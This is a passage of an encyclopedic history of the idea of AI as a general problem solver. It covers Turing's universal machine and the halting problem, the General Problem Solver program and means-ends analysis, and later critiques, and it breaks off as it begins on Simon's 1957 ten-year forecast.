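# AI as a general problem solver: where the claim came from and what it has led people to expect

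## What it means to call a machine a general problem solver

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do things people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, playing games, planning or holding a conversation. For most of the field's history, each program handled one kind of task. But since the 1950s some researchers, and later some companies, have claimed to have built, or to know how to build, a machine that can solve problems on any subject. The claim is hard to assess because "general" has had at least five meanings, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

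### Five senses of "general"

A machine is *computationally universal* if it can carry out any computation it is given a program for. An ordinary laptop has this property. The same hardware can run a spreadsheet, a chess game or a weather model, but somebody has to write each program first.

A *general method* is a single procedure that people can apply to many kinds of problem, whatever their subject, once they have described each problem in the right form. One example is checking every possible answer in turn, which works on both a sudoku and a bicycle lock. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1957, was named for the ambition to create such a method.

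*Breadth* is the range of tasks a system performs well. A chatbot that drafts contracts, translates Portuguese and finds errors in code has more breadth than a chess program that beats every human player.

*Learning ability* is how quickly, and with how little experience, a system becomes competent at tasks nobody prepared it for. A child who picks up an unfamiliar card game in two rounds has a lot of it. Some theorists have tried to define it precisely through mathematical definitions of universal intelligence.

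The *instrumental claim* is that once people have built intelligence, they can use it to solve the remaining problems of science and society. Anyone who expects a sufficiently capable AI to cure cancer, but cannot say how, is making this claim.

None of these implies the next. A laptop with an empty disk is universal, but it solves nothing until a programmer supplies a method. The mathematics below shows that for some classes of question, no programmer can supply one.

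A general method, in turn, may give almost no breadth. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field written in 1960, Marvin Minsky called a problem well-defined if there is a systematic way to tell whether a proposed solution is acceptable. He observed that all such problems are in one sense trivial, because a blind search through every possibility will eventually find a solution if one exists, but the search can take far too long. He estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 move choices for checkers and 10^120 for chess, and that a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to search chess. He also doubted that any one simple mechanism would yield an efficient and general problem-solving machine, and expected that an intelligent machine would need a variety of mechanisms arranged in hierarchies. If he was right, breadth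 might come from many partial methods working together, none of them general.

A system could perform many tasks without being able to learn new ones. If an engineer put a thousand specialised programs behind one menu, the result would be very broad but could not handle a task that none of the programs covered.

The step from learning ability to the instrumental claim is easier to miss, because a fast learner sounds like the right tool for an unsolved problem. But people are fast learners, and they have worked on cancer, poverty and war for a long time without solving them. Some problems can't be solved without experiments that take years to run, and others persist because the people involved want different things. A defender of the instrumental claim can answer that a machine that learned faster than any person, and ran in many copies, would have a better chance. That may be true, but it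 rests on a further premise about what is keeping each problem unsolved, and that premise needs its own evidence.

### Reason as a universal instrument

The hope of one method for every question is much older than the computer. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher who died around 1316, devised an "art" that used lettered paper discs. Nine letters stood for attributes of God such as goodness, greatness and wisdom. Turning three concentric discs combined the letters in new ways (nine letters give 84 different sets of three), and each combination suggested a question or an argument. Llull hoped these would persuade Muslims and Jews of the truth of Christianity. The user could produce combinations without thinking, but still had to work out what each one meant and whether it was true.

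In *Discourse on the method* (1637), René Descartes argued that machines could not match the generality of human reason. He imagined machines that looked like human beings and copied their actions as far as was practically possible, and proposed two tests that would still expose them. First, a machine might utter words when touched in a particular place, but it could not arrange words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence. Second, machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, because "reason is an universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs each need a particular arrangement for a particular action. He concluded that no machine could in practice hold enough different organs to act in every situation in life.

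On this view, great skill at one task is not evidence of reason. Descartes pointed out that a clock, made only of wheels and weights, measures time better than a person does. Some animals surpass people in some actions but show no skill at all in many others, and he took this unevenness as proof that they lack reason. His criterion for a mind was breadth of skill. He argued that a machine could not in practice have enough parts to meet it, but this argument holds only if every new kind of action requires a new physical part.

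Thomas Hobbes took the opposing view in *Of Reason, and Science*, the fifth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651). Reason, he wrote, is "nothing but Reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names with agreed meanings. Logicians add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism; lawyers add laws and facts to find what is right and wrong in private conduct. If all reasoning is a kind of arithmetic, then one general method serves every subject. Hobbes still expected disagreement. He wrote that even arithmeticians make mistakes, and that two parties who dispute an account must agree on an arbitrator and accept his ruling, or else fight or leave the matter undecided.

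Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that a better notation could let people settle disputes by calculation, without an arbitrator. In a passage quoted in Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012), he imagined a universal writing with which people "could calculate in every sort of matter" and find proofs as they do in algebra. Li (2023) sets out the steps in *Operatio per characteres*. Leibniz wanted to break every complex concept down into simple ones, catalogue the simple ones, assign each a letter or number, and combine these signs to build all other ideas. Errors of reasoning would become errors of calculation. In an 1898 translation reproduced by Today in Science History, he says that two philosophers would then have no more need to dispute than two accountants. In *The True Method*, he proposed to answer anyone who doubted a conclusion with "Let us calculate, sir" and settle the matter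 with pen and ink. Anybody could check the result by repeating the calculation or by a test like casting out nines, which checks a sum through its digits.

Leibniz promised only that his calculation would yield whatever answers the available information allowed. Supplying that information would be an enormous task, because the notation presupposed an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, which, Couturat explains, was to begin with definitions of all the simple terms. The method was general only once someone had described the whole world in the right form. Later general methods would also owe a good part of their apparent power to the person who put the information into a form the method could use.

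### One machine for every program

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert posed the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, which made part of Leibniz's hope precise. The problem is to find a mechanical procedure that takes any formula in a standard system of logic and determines, in a finite number of steps, whether the formula is provable. With such a procedure, people could use calculation alone to answer any mathematical question they could write in that logic.

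Proving that no such procedure exists requires a definition of a procedure. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) started with a person doing sums on squared paper. The person uses a finite number of symbols, can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and has a finite number of "states of mind". The current state of mind and the symbols in view are the only things that determine the person's next step. Turing replaced the person with a machine that has a finite list of internal configurations and a paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine scans one square, and its configuration and the scanned symbol together determine what it does. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its configuration. One of his examples, a machine with four configurations,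 prints 0, moves right twice, prints 1, moves right twice and repeats, producing 010101 without end.

Turing argued that machines this simple can compute anything a person could compute by following rules. He conceded that arguments for this claim must rest on intuition. To support it, he showed that many familiar numbers, including π, are computable in his sense, and that his definition picks out the same sequences as a very different one by the American logician Alonzo Church.

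A table of rules is a string of symbols. Turing showed how to write any machine's table as a string of letters and then as a whole number; the machine that prints 010101 becomes a number of 47 digits. The description of a machine M can so be written on another machine's tape, which makes the universal machine possible. The universal machine keeps a running record of M's situation, meaning the symbols on M's tape, the square M is scanning and M's present configuration. At every step it finds the rule in the description that fits this situation, writes out the next situation, and prints any digit M would have printed. One fixed machine can therefore do the work of every other, a property called computational universality. This removes the premise Descartes relied on, because the machine can perform a new kind of action when given a new description, without new parts.

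Treating a program as data also produces the limit. The modern version of the argument concerns halting, that is, whether a program eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose someone had written a program, Tester, that takes the text of any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program stops on that input. They could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program and uses Tester to check whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary loops for ever if Tester reports that the program stops, and stops if Tester reports that it runs for ever. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Tester reports about it. Tester is wrong in either case, so nobody can write a program that does what Tester is supposed to do.

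In his own version of the problem, Turing asked whether a given machine goes on printing digits forever. He showed that no test can settle this for every machine, because a machine built on such a test would, on reaching its own number in the list of machines, have to copy a digit from itself that it had not yet produced. He used this result to prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. If a procedure could decide whether each formula is provable, it could also decide whether each machine ever prints a 0, which is impossible. Hilbert's decision problem, which asks for such a procedure, therefore has no solution, as Church had already shown by a different method.

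This result is about uniform procedures, and people often take it to be stronger than it is. Turing described a sequence of digits that no machine can compute in full. He remarked that, as far as he knew, people might still be able to find any particular number of its digits, but that after enough of them they would need "an essentially new method". So no method is perfectly general, even within mathematics. It does not follow that machines must fail at the problems people care about, or that people would do better.

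### From the universal machine to thought

Fourteen years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague, with an "imitation game". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing then restricted the machines to digital computers and used universality to argue that this restriction loses almost no generality.

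The argument relies on what Turing called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks between three positions and lights a lamp in one of them. A table that lists each state, each input and the state that follows describes such a machine completely. Anyone with the table can predict what the machine will do, and so can a digital computer. With enough speed and storage, the computer can give the same answers as the other machine, and no interrogator could tell them apart. The number of states can be immense, about 2^165,000 for the computer then working at Manchester, but this is no obstacle in principle. So if any discrete-state machine could do well in the imitation game, one particular digital computer could do equally well, given more storage, more speed and a suitable program.

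Turing admitted that brains do not jump between discrete states as digital computers do. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact output, but if the interrogator asked for π, the computer could pass for the analyser by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with sensible probabilities. The reply is fair for such a simple device, but extending it to a brain assumes that the fine detail of nerve impulses makes no noticeable difference in conversation. Turing found this assumption plausible but did not demonstrate it.

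He also considered whether his 1936 theorem counted against him, since it shows that any given machine must get some questions wrong or leave them unanswered. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel superior when a machine does. He added that a person might outdo one machine on a question it fails, but not all machines at once.

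The larger gap in the argument is that it begins "given the table", and nobody had a table for a human mind. Another of Turing's examples shows how hard it would be to get one by observation. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to an untried number. He was answering critics who argued that because no complete laws of human behaviour were known, none existed. His example applies equally to a programmer who hopes to write down a mind by watching what people do.

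Turing saw that the remaining problem was mainly programming. He guessed that a good player of the imitation game would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish, if none of their work had to be discarded. He preferred the shortcut of writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through signals that work as rewards and punishments. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. His argument thus moves from computational universality, which he had proved, to learning ability, for which he had only a research proposal. He acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland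 quotes in an introduction to the paper, said that Turing intended it less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

### AGI, timelines and two kinds of expectation

Turing also predicted in his paper that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing. Near the end of the paper he went beyond this narrow test and expressed the hope, without giving a date, that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

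What Turing hoped for is now usually called *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual tasks. The definition is mainly about breadth, but people who use the term disagree over whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, whether the system must learn new tasks unaided, whether physical work counts, and whether the machine has to be cheaper than the person as well as equally good.

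A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50 per cent likely. Someone who puts the chance of AGI at 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2045 has a timeline of 2045, but also thinks there is an even chance that AGI will come later or never.

Expectations about AI therefore have two parts, the date and the range of capabilities, and either can change without the other. Two forecasters may both name 2040, but one expects software that does most office work and the other expects a machine that ends disease. The second forecast adds the instrumental claim to AGI. Two others may agree about every system that engineers will build over the next twenty years and still name dates for AGI a decade apart, because one would accept a system as AGI that the other would reject.

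## The General Problem Solver program, 1957 to 1969

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was an attempt to write a general method as a working program. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built it. Newell and Shaw, a programmer, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Simon, a political scientist and economist, taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. In 1955 and 1956 the three had written the Logic Theorist, which History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* describes as the first program deliberately engineered to mimic human problem solving.

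The Logic Theorist searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from a theorem, looking for axioms or earlier theorems from which it would follow, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter. But its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided the search, were useful only in logic. The three men who developed the program had found them largely by thinking about how they would prove a theorem themselves.

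For the next program they collected evidence from other people, giving college sophomores problems in symbolic logic, asking them to think aloud, and recording what they said and wrote. They designed GPS to try to reproduce the students' behaviour, so it was a psychological theory as well as a piece of engineering. HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, lists a "preliminary description" of GPS among the working papers of 1957.

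The interest in heuristics had an older source in George Polya, the Hungarian mathematician whose *How to Solve It* (1945) offers students general advice such as drawing a figure or looking for a related problem. As an undergraduate in physics, Newell took every course Polya taught. How much Polya shaped GPS is uncertain. The early papers on the Logic Theorist and GPS do not cite him, and looking back in 1983, Newell found little explicit influence, though he suspected an implicit one. Polya's book does raise a question that Newell, Shaw and Simon asked in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, a conference paper printed in Computers and Automation (1959): how do very general injunctions like "Draw a figure" or "Simplify" have their effects?

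### What the authors meant by "general"

GPS works on problems that someone has described in terms of *objects* and *operators*. An object is a state of affairs, and an operator is anything that turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In a proof, the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference. In programming, the objects are the contents of the computer's memory and the operators are the computer's instructions. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that turns the starting object into the desired one.

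The program had two parts. One contained the method, which used only common nouns such as "object", "operator", "difference" and "goal". The other contained the subject matter, such as what counts as an object in trigonometry and what each operator does to it. Only the method was GPS "properly speaking", and a person had to write a new version of the other part for each subject. The program's authors called it "general" because of this "factorization of problem-solving heuristics from subject matter" and because it could use the same heuristics on different subjects.

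This claim is narrower than the name suggests. It could be true even if GPS failed at nearly every problem and could not learn a new subject.

### Means-ends analysis

The main heuristic in GPS was *means-ends analysis*, which the 1959 paper introduces with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one. That is a difficulty of communication, which a telephone can remove. At each step he compares his present situation with the one he wants, picks out a difference, and looks for something that reduces that kind of difference. If he can't use it yet, making it usable becomes the next problem.

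GPS did this with three types of goal, each with its own method.

- *Transform* object a into object b. GPS compares the two and picks the most important difference. It sets the goal of reducing that difference, which, if it succeeds, yields a new object c. It then sets the goal of transforming c into b.
- *Reduce* a difference between a and b. GPS looks for an operator that affects this kind of difference and sets the goal of applying it to a.
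- *Apply* an operator to a. GPS checks whether a has the form the operator requires. If it does, GPS produces the result. If not, it sets the goal of transforming a into that form.

The three methods call one another. A transform goal leads to a reduce goal, which leads to an apply goal, which may lead to another transform goal. The program can use the same methods at many levels of one problem at once.

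To choose an operator, GPS uses a *table of connections*, which shows which operators affect which kinds of difference. In the nursery school example, the table would connect distance with cars and communication with telephones. For the logic version of GPS, its designers filled in the table by hand, though they thought it would be easy to write a program that worked it out from the operators.

GPS also needs a ranking of differences from hardest to easiest, because removing a hard difference is worthwhile even if it creates an easier one. In the ranking for logic, a missing letter was the most serious difference, followed by surplus letters, letters that occur the wrong number of times, wrong signs, wrong connectives (words such as "and" and "or"), wrong grouping and wrong order. Any difference between whole expressions outranked any difference between their parts.

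Since every goal can produce more goals, the tree could grow without limit. GPS therefore evaluates each goal before working on it, and rejects those that seem not worth achieving or unlikely to succeed. For example, GPS drops a new goal if it requires removing a difference that is no easier to remove than the one GPS was already working on.

### A short problem, worked through

One of its developers' examples shows how the parts of GPS work together. GPS starts with the expression "R and (if not-P then Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and R", where P, Q and R stand for any statements. It has twelve rules of logic as operators, and three matter here. *Swap* exchanges the two sides of an "and" or an "or". *Rewrite* turns "if A then B" into "not-A or B", or the reverse. A third rule, here called *exchange*, turns "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)", or the reverse.

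GPS first compares the two expressions as wholes. Both are "and" statements, but R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table of connections links differences of position with swap, and the expression has the form that swap requires, so GPS applies swap.

GPS then compares the result with the target again. The right-hand sides now agree, but the left has an "if ... then" where the target has an "or", so GPS looks for an operator that changes connectives. It finds exchange first, but in this direction exchange applies only to an "or". To use it, GPS would first have to change the "if ... then" to an "or", which is the change it was already trying to make. The difficulty test rejects this goal. Without such a test, the program could go on setting the same goal for ever. The next operator in the table, rewrite, does apply, and because two negations cancel, it turns "if not-P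 then Q" into "P or Q". One difference of position remains, and a second swap removes it.

| Expression | Step that produced it |
|---|---|
| R and (if not-P then Q) | given |
| (if not-P then Q) and R | swap |
| (P or Q) and R | rewrite, on the left side |
| (Q or P) and R | swap, on the left side |

The solution took 16 goals, counting the rejected one. To show that the same method worked outside logic, the authors had GPS prove the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. GPS replaced the tangent and cotangent with sines and cosines, multiplied out, and used the rule that sin²x + cos²x = 1. The proof took 33 goals. The three goal types and the ranking principle carried over from logic, but the objects and operators were new, and a set of tests replaced the simple table that had connected operators with differences.

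### Going round in a circle

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a *planning* method to compensate. With it, GPS strips details from a problem, solves the simpler version, and uses that solution as a plan for the original. They illustrated the method with a harder logic problem, getting from "(if R then not-P) and (if not-R then Q)" to "not (not-Q and P)". Without the connectives, the negations and the order of the letters, the problem becomes getting from (PR)(QR) to (PQ).

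In the simplified problem GPS found several plans. The first failed when the program tried to carry it out with the details restored. The second plan, which worked, was to take the two halves of the expression separately and then chain them through R, which they share. "If not-R then Q" implies "if not-Q then R", and since R implies not-P, it follows that "if not-Q then not-P". Two more rewritings give the target. The complete solution took 25 goals.

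Planning saves effort because the number of possible sequences of operators grows exponentially with their length, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If ten operators are available at every step, there are a billion sequences of nine steps. Splitting the problem into three problems of three steps each reduces the total to three thousand.

Newell and Simon used the same logic problem in their 1961 paper, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, which compares a trace of the program with the words of a student solving the problem aloud. The trace shows means-ends analysis without a plan. The letter R occurs in the starting expression but not in the target, so GPS tries to remove it. It tests keeping only the left or right half of the expression, but the target contains both P and Q, and the left half has no Q while the right half has no P. GPS treats a missing letter as the most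 serious kind of difference, so it rejects both halves, although the successful plan begins by taking them.

GPS next tries a rule that would merge the two Rs into one by changing "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)". The rule needs an "or" in each half, so the program rewrites the left half as "not-R or not-P" and the right half as "R or Q". The two Rs now have opposite signs, so the rule still does not fit. To change the sign, GPS rewrites the right half again, which turns "R or Q" back into "if not-R then Q", the expression it had one step earlier. The program gives this expression a new label, as if it were a new result, and again sets the goal of changing the connective to "or". It then rejects that goal and has nothing left to try.

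The student took a similar path at first. He thought of dropping one half, saw that he would lose a letter he needed, and proposed rewriting both halves to use the merging rule. This resemblance interested Newell and Simon, and it has some weight as evidence about human thought. The episode is less encouraging about general problem solving, because although each of GPS's moves was a sensible response to the difference it was working on, the program did not compare the expression it had reached with those it had already tried.

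The 1959 paper had warned that its examples followed the correct path and left out most of the trial and error. It described problem solving as "the battle of selection techniques against a space of possibilities" that keeps growing exponentially. It also predicted that, beyond a certain point, most of the program's heuristics would have to be devoted to discovering special heuristics for each subject. In trigonometry, for example, GPS would need to learn to reduce everything to sines and cosines, which it had done in the paper's example, but only in a cumbersome way. The paper still expressed "some hope" that GPS might be capable of the common-sense thinking that gets most people through the day. Its evidence was the story about the nursery school, which no program had worked out.

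### Eleven tasks for one program

Whether one program could in fact handle many subjects was the question George Ernst took up with Newell in the 1960s. They published a paper in 1967, *Some Issues of Representation in a General Problem Solver*, and a book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), which revised a thesis completed at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1966. They tried a new version of GPS on eleven tasks. Seven were puzzles of the sort found in books of recreations, and the others came from mathematics, logic, grammar and intelligence tests. In GPS's terms, the tasks look like this:

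| Task | Objects | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals: get three of each over a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries | who is on which bank, and where the boat is | a boat trip |
| Father and two sons: cross in a boat that can carry only a limited weight | the same | a boat trip |
| Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs to another peg, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | which disc is on which peg | moving one disc |
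| Monkey and bananas: reach fruit hung too high | positions of monkey, box and fruit | walking, pushing, climbing, grasping |
| Three coins: make all three show the same face in exactly three moves | the faces showing and the moves used | turning over two coins |
| Water jugs: measure out a quantity with two jugs of other sizes | the amount in each jug | filling, emptying, pouring |
| Bridges of Königsberg: cross each of seven bridges once | the walker's position and the bridges crossed | crossing a bridge |
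| Symbolic integration | mathematical expressions | rules of calculus and algebra |
| A theorem in predicate logic | logical formulas | rules of inference |
| Parsing a sentence | words and phrases with grammatical labels | rules of grammar |
| Continuing a series of letters | partial descriptions of the pattern | relations such as "next letter" |

Besides the objects and operators, a person had to give GPS the starting situation, a description of the goal and a ranked list of the differences that mattered.

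Solving all of these problems with one program was a real achievement in generality, and few programs of the 1960s could have handled both a river-crossing puzzle and an integral. But a patient adult can solve most of these problems on paper. Ernst and Newell had set out to widen the range of tasks GPS could handle rather than to make it solve harder problems, and they found that the two aims conflict.

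The difficulty lies in how the program represents a problem. The older GPS stored each operator as a pair of patterns, an input and an output, like "A and B" and "B and A". This suits rules of logic, but a simple pair of patterns can't express a boat trip in the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which changes the number of people on each bank and is legal only if nobody gets eaten. In the three-coins puzzle the goal is any arrangement in which the faces match, so GPS can't compare the present situation with a single finished object. Ernst and Newell needed richer kinds of object, operator and goal to describe such tasks. But GPS's methods depended on comparing any two objects, naming the difference and finding an operator for it, and each addition to the language made those steps harder to carry out.

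A method meant for every subject also cannot use the features that make one subject easy. A program that deals only with integrals can use tricks specific to integrals, and it will do better on them than a program that works only with objects and differences. In another 1969 paper, on ill-structured problems, Newell observed that the more general a method is, the less power it has on any particular problem.

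The Königsberg bridge problem is the clearest example of this limit. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no walk could cross each of the city's bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if at most two land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. GPS could try one route after another, but it could not express Euler's argument using its list of crossings, because the argument is about a property of the whole map.

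### How much of the work the description did

For several of these tasks, most of the thinking goes into writing the description. A person who describes the missionaries problem to GPS has already decided that only the numbers on each bank and the position of the boat matter, and that nobody can swim, build a bridge or overload the boat. Those decisions make the search small by leaving only a few dozen possible situations. The search still isn't trivial, because the solution requires taking two people back across the river at one point, which looks like a step away from the goal.

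The Tower of Hanoi is a more extreme case. If the person ranks the differences by disc size, with the largest disc as the most serious, means-ends analysis leads to the standard solution almost without a mistake. To move the largest disc, the program must first move the smaller ones onto the spare peg, which is the same problem with one disc fewer. Without the ranking, GPS has a much worse guide to the same puzzle, so whoever thinks of the ranking has supplied most of the strategy.

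Even the choice of notation can reduce the work left to GPS. In the trigonometric example, the rules ignored the order of terms in a sum or product, so GPS never had to set a goal of swapping them, as it did in logic. If the rules had treated "and" and "or" in the same way, the logic problem worked through above would have needed one operator instead of three.

However, a person could describe a problem for GPS without knowing the solution. Until programs of this kind existed, most programmers had to know how to solve a problem before they could get a computer to solve it. Given the objects, operators and differences, GPS found sequences of steps that nobody had put in. But it could not distinguish a good description from a bad one or replace one with another. It needed far less information than Leibniz's encyclopedia was meant to hold, but a person who understood the problem still had to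 supply it.

This also explains why GPS could be applied only to "well-defined" problems, such as theorems, word puzzles and chess, a limit noted in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*. In these problems, somebody has already fixed the operators, or permitted steps, and what counts as success. A dispute between neighbours or a fall in a company's sales comes without a list of operators, and working them out is a large part of solving it.

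### The claim after the program

Newell and Simon kept the idea of general intelligence after GPS reached its limits. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell's later work focused increasingly on finding and overcoming the inflexibilities that kept GPS and the other early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

Simon meanwhile applied means-ends analysis to programming. His Heuristic Compiler of the early 1960s searched for a series of instructions that would lead from one description of a computer's memory to another. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) describes getting the program running again and quotes Simon's statement that he made no claims for it as a practical way to build compilers. Looking back in 1984, Simon called systems that wrote programs by this kind of search "almost toy systems".

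Newell and Simon made the broadest version of the claim in their lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, published in 1976. Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* was that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of the same scope as people's. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes to create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. The expressions can stand for things in the world or for instructions that the machine carries out. An ordinary computer with a suitable program is one example, and they considered a human being another.

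The hypothesis makes two predictions. If symbols are *necessary*, anything with general intelligence will turn out on examination to be a symbol system. If they are *sufficient*, any large enough symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. GPS offers some support for the second prediction, because it showed that a symbol system could solve problems on several subjects. But the hypothesis does not depend on GPS being a good program. Someone who believes it can blame every failure on how the system was organised and look for a better way to organise it. The claim was no longer about a method that Newell and Simon had written down but about a class of machines in which such a method must exist, and no list of tasks like Ernst and Newell's could refute it. Newell and Simon called it an empirical hypothesis and held that the evidence for it would accumulate over years of building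 and testing systems.

Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, was the most direct attempt to find that organisation. Like GPS, it treats a task as a search through situations by means of operators. When its knowledge does not determine what to do next, it reaches an *impasse* and automatically sets itself the goal of resolving it. If it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule so that it need not repeat the search in similar cases. This process, called *chunking*, addresses a gap that Newell and his colleagues had admitted in 1959, when the only learning they could point to in GPS was a possible program for filling in the table of connections. In a 1987 paper, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom called Soar "an architecture for general intelligence". That is a more modest description than "solver", because an architecture is a fixed structure that relies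 mostly on knowledge to solve problems, and people still had to supply much of that knowledge.

Newell and Simon's approach lost influence among psychologists. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, writes that it dominated research on problem solving for more than three decades, but argues that their search for general strategies failed and that by the early 1990s the approach no longer drove research on complex thinking. Engineers kept more of the approach. Like the General Problem Solver, STRIPS, a planning program written around 1970 to guide a mobile robot, looked for differences between the current situation and the goal and for actions that would remove them.

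### Whether the name misled people

In the same year as the symbol system hypothesis, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked the way his colleagues named their programs. He worked in AI himself and wanted the field to be more self-critical. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) calls labels such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" on pieces of code "wishful mnemonics". McDermott argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show, and is likely to mislead himself more than anyone. He thought the researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still persuade people that it understands something.

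GPS was one of McDermott's examples. In the passage reproduced in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he says that the initials had by then become a colourless term for "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but that the full name had once caused everybody "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He proposed LFGNS instead, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which is an accurate description. The network is the set of situations joined by operators, and the local features are the differences between the present situation and the goal. The 1961 trace shows this kind of search going wrong, when GPS returned to an expression it had just left.

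McDermott did not measure the excitement or trace it to the name, and there were other reasons for it. In 1957 Simon and Newell had publicly predicted what computers would do within ten years, and those predictions would have attracted attention whatever the program was called. The magazine that printed their 1959 paper chose it and two others from the 55 at a conference in Paris. Its editor, Edmund Berkeley, said that the three seemed to contain interesting ideas and evidence of accomplishment, and to help show where computers were going. He had the paper itself, which defines "general" on its second page, so the title alone can't explain his interest.

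There is somewhat better evidence that the name shaped later accounts. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* says that the program's creators intended it to work as a "universal problem solver machine", which is more than they claimed in 1959. Shwartz (2020), in *AI Meets Natural Stupidity Revisited*, calls the program a pioneering achievement whose performance fell far short of its grandiose name. Both treat the name as the claim and judge the program against it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends McDermott's complaint to researchers' tests. Her examples include the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which in her view does not measure a general ability to understand language. She argues that how people talk about a machine's abilities influences how general they think those abilities are.

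Still, the name is partly defensible. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained what they meant by "general", and the program was general in that sense, because the same three goal types worked in both logic and trigonometry. McDermott's alternative describes how the program searched but leaves out its new idea, the separation of method from subject, which STRIPS and Soar adopted. Naming the program after an ambition also gave Ernst and Newell something to test, and they wrote a book about how many kinds of problem GPS could handle. People would have had less reason to ask that question if it had been called a network searcher from the start.

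"Solver" is harder to defend, because a person had to choose the objects, list the operators, and name and order the differences before the program could work on a problem. The word suggests that a person can bring a problem and take away a solution without this preparation. The 1959 paper describes the preparation plainly, but many people heard the name and never read the paper.

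## The ten-year forecast of 1957 and the Lighthill report of 1973

GPS was still a preliminary description when Simon told an audience what programs like it would achieve within ten years. The assumption behind his forecast was a little older. In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study of what it called artificial intelligence, to be carried out by ten people the next summer. John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and Marvin Minsky was at Harvard. The other two proposers were Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory.

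The Dartmouth proposal was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Turing's 1950 argument required a table of the mind's behaviour, which nobody had, and the Dartmouth conjecture implied that somebody could write one. The conjecture did not include a date by which this would be done.

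The four promised much less for the summer itself, a "significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems that included language, abstraction and self-improvement. Their idea about language was that much of thinking consists of manipulating words according to rules, but they admitted that nobody had stated this precisely or worked out an example. They also noted, as Minsky would again in 1960, that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient, a point critics would later accuse the field of overlooking.

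### Simon's lecture

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's members used mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as their joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

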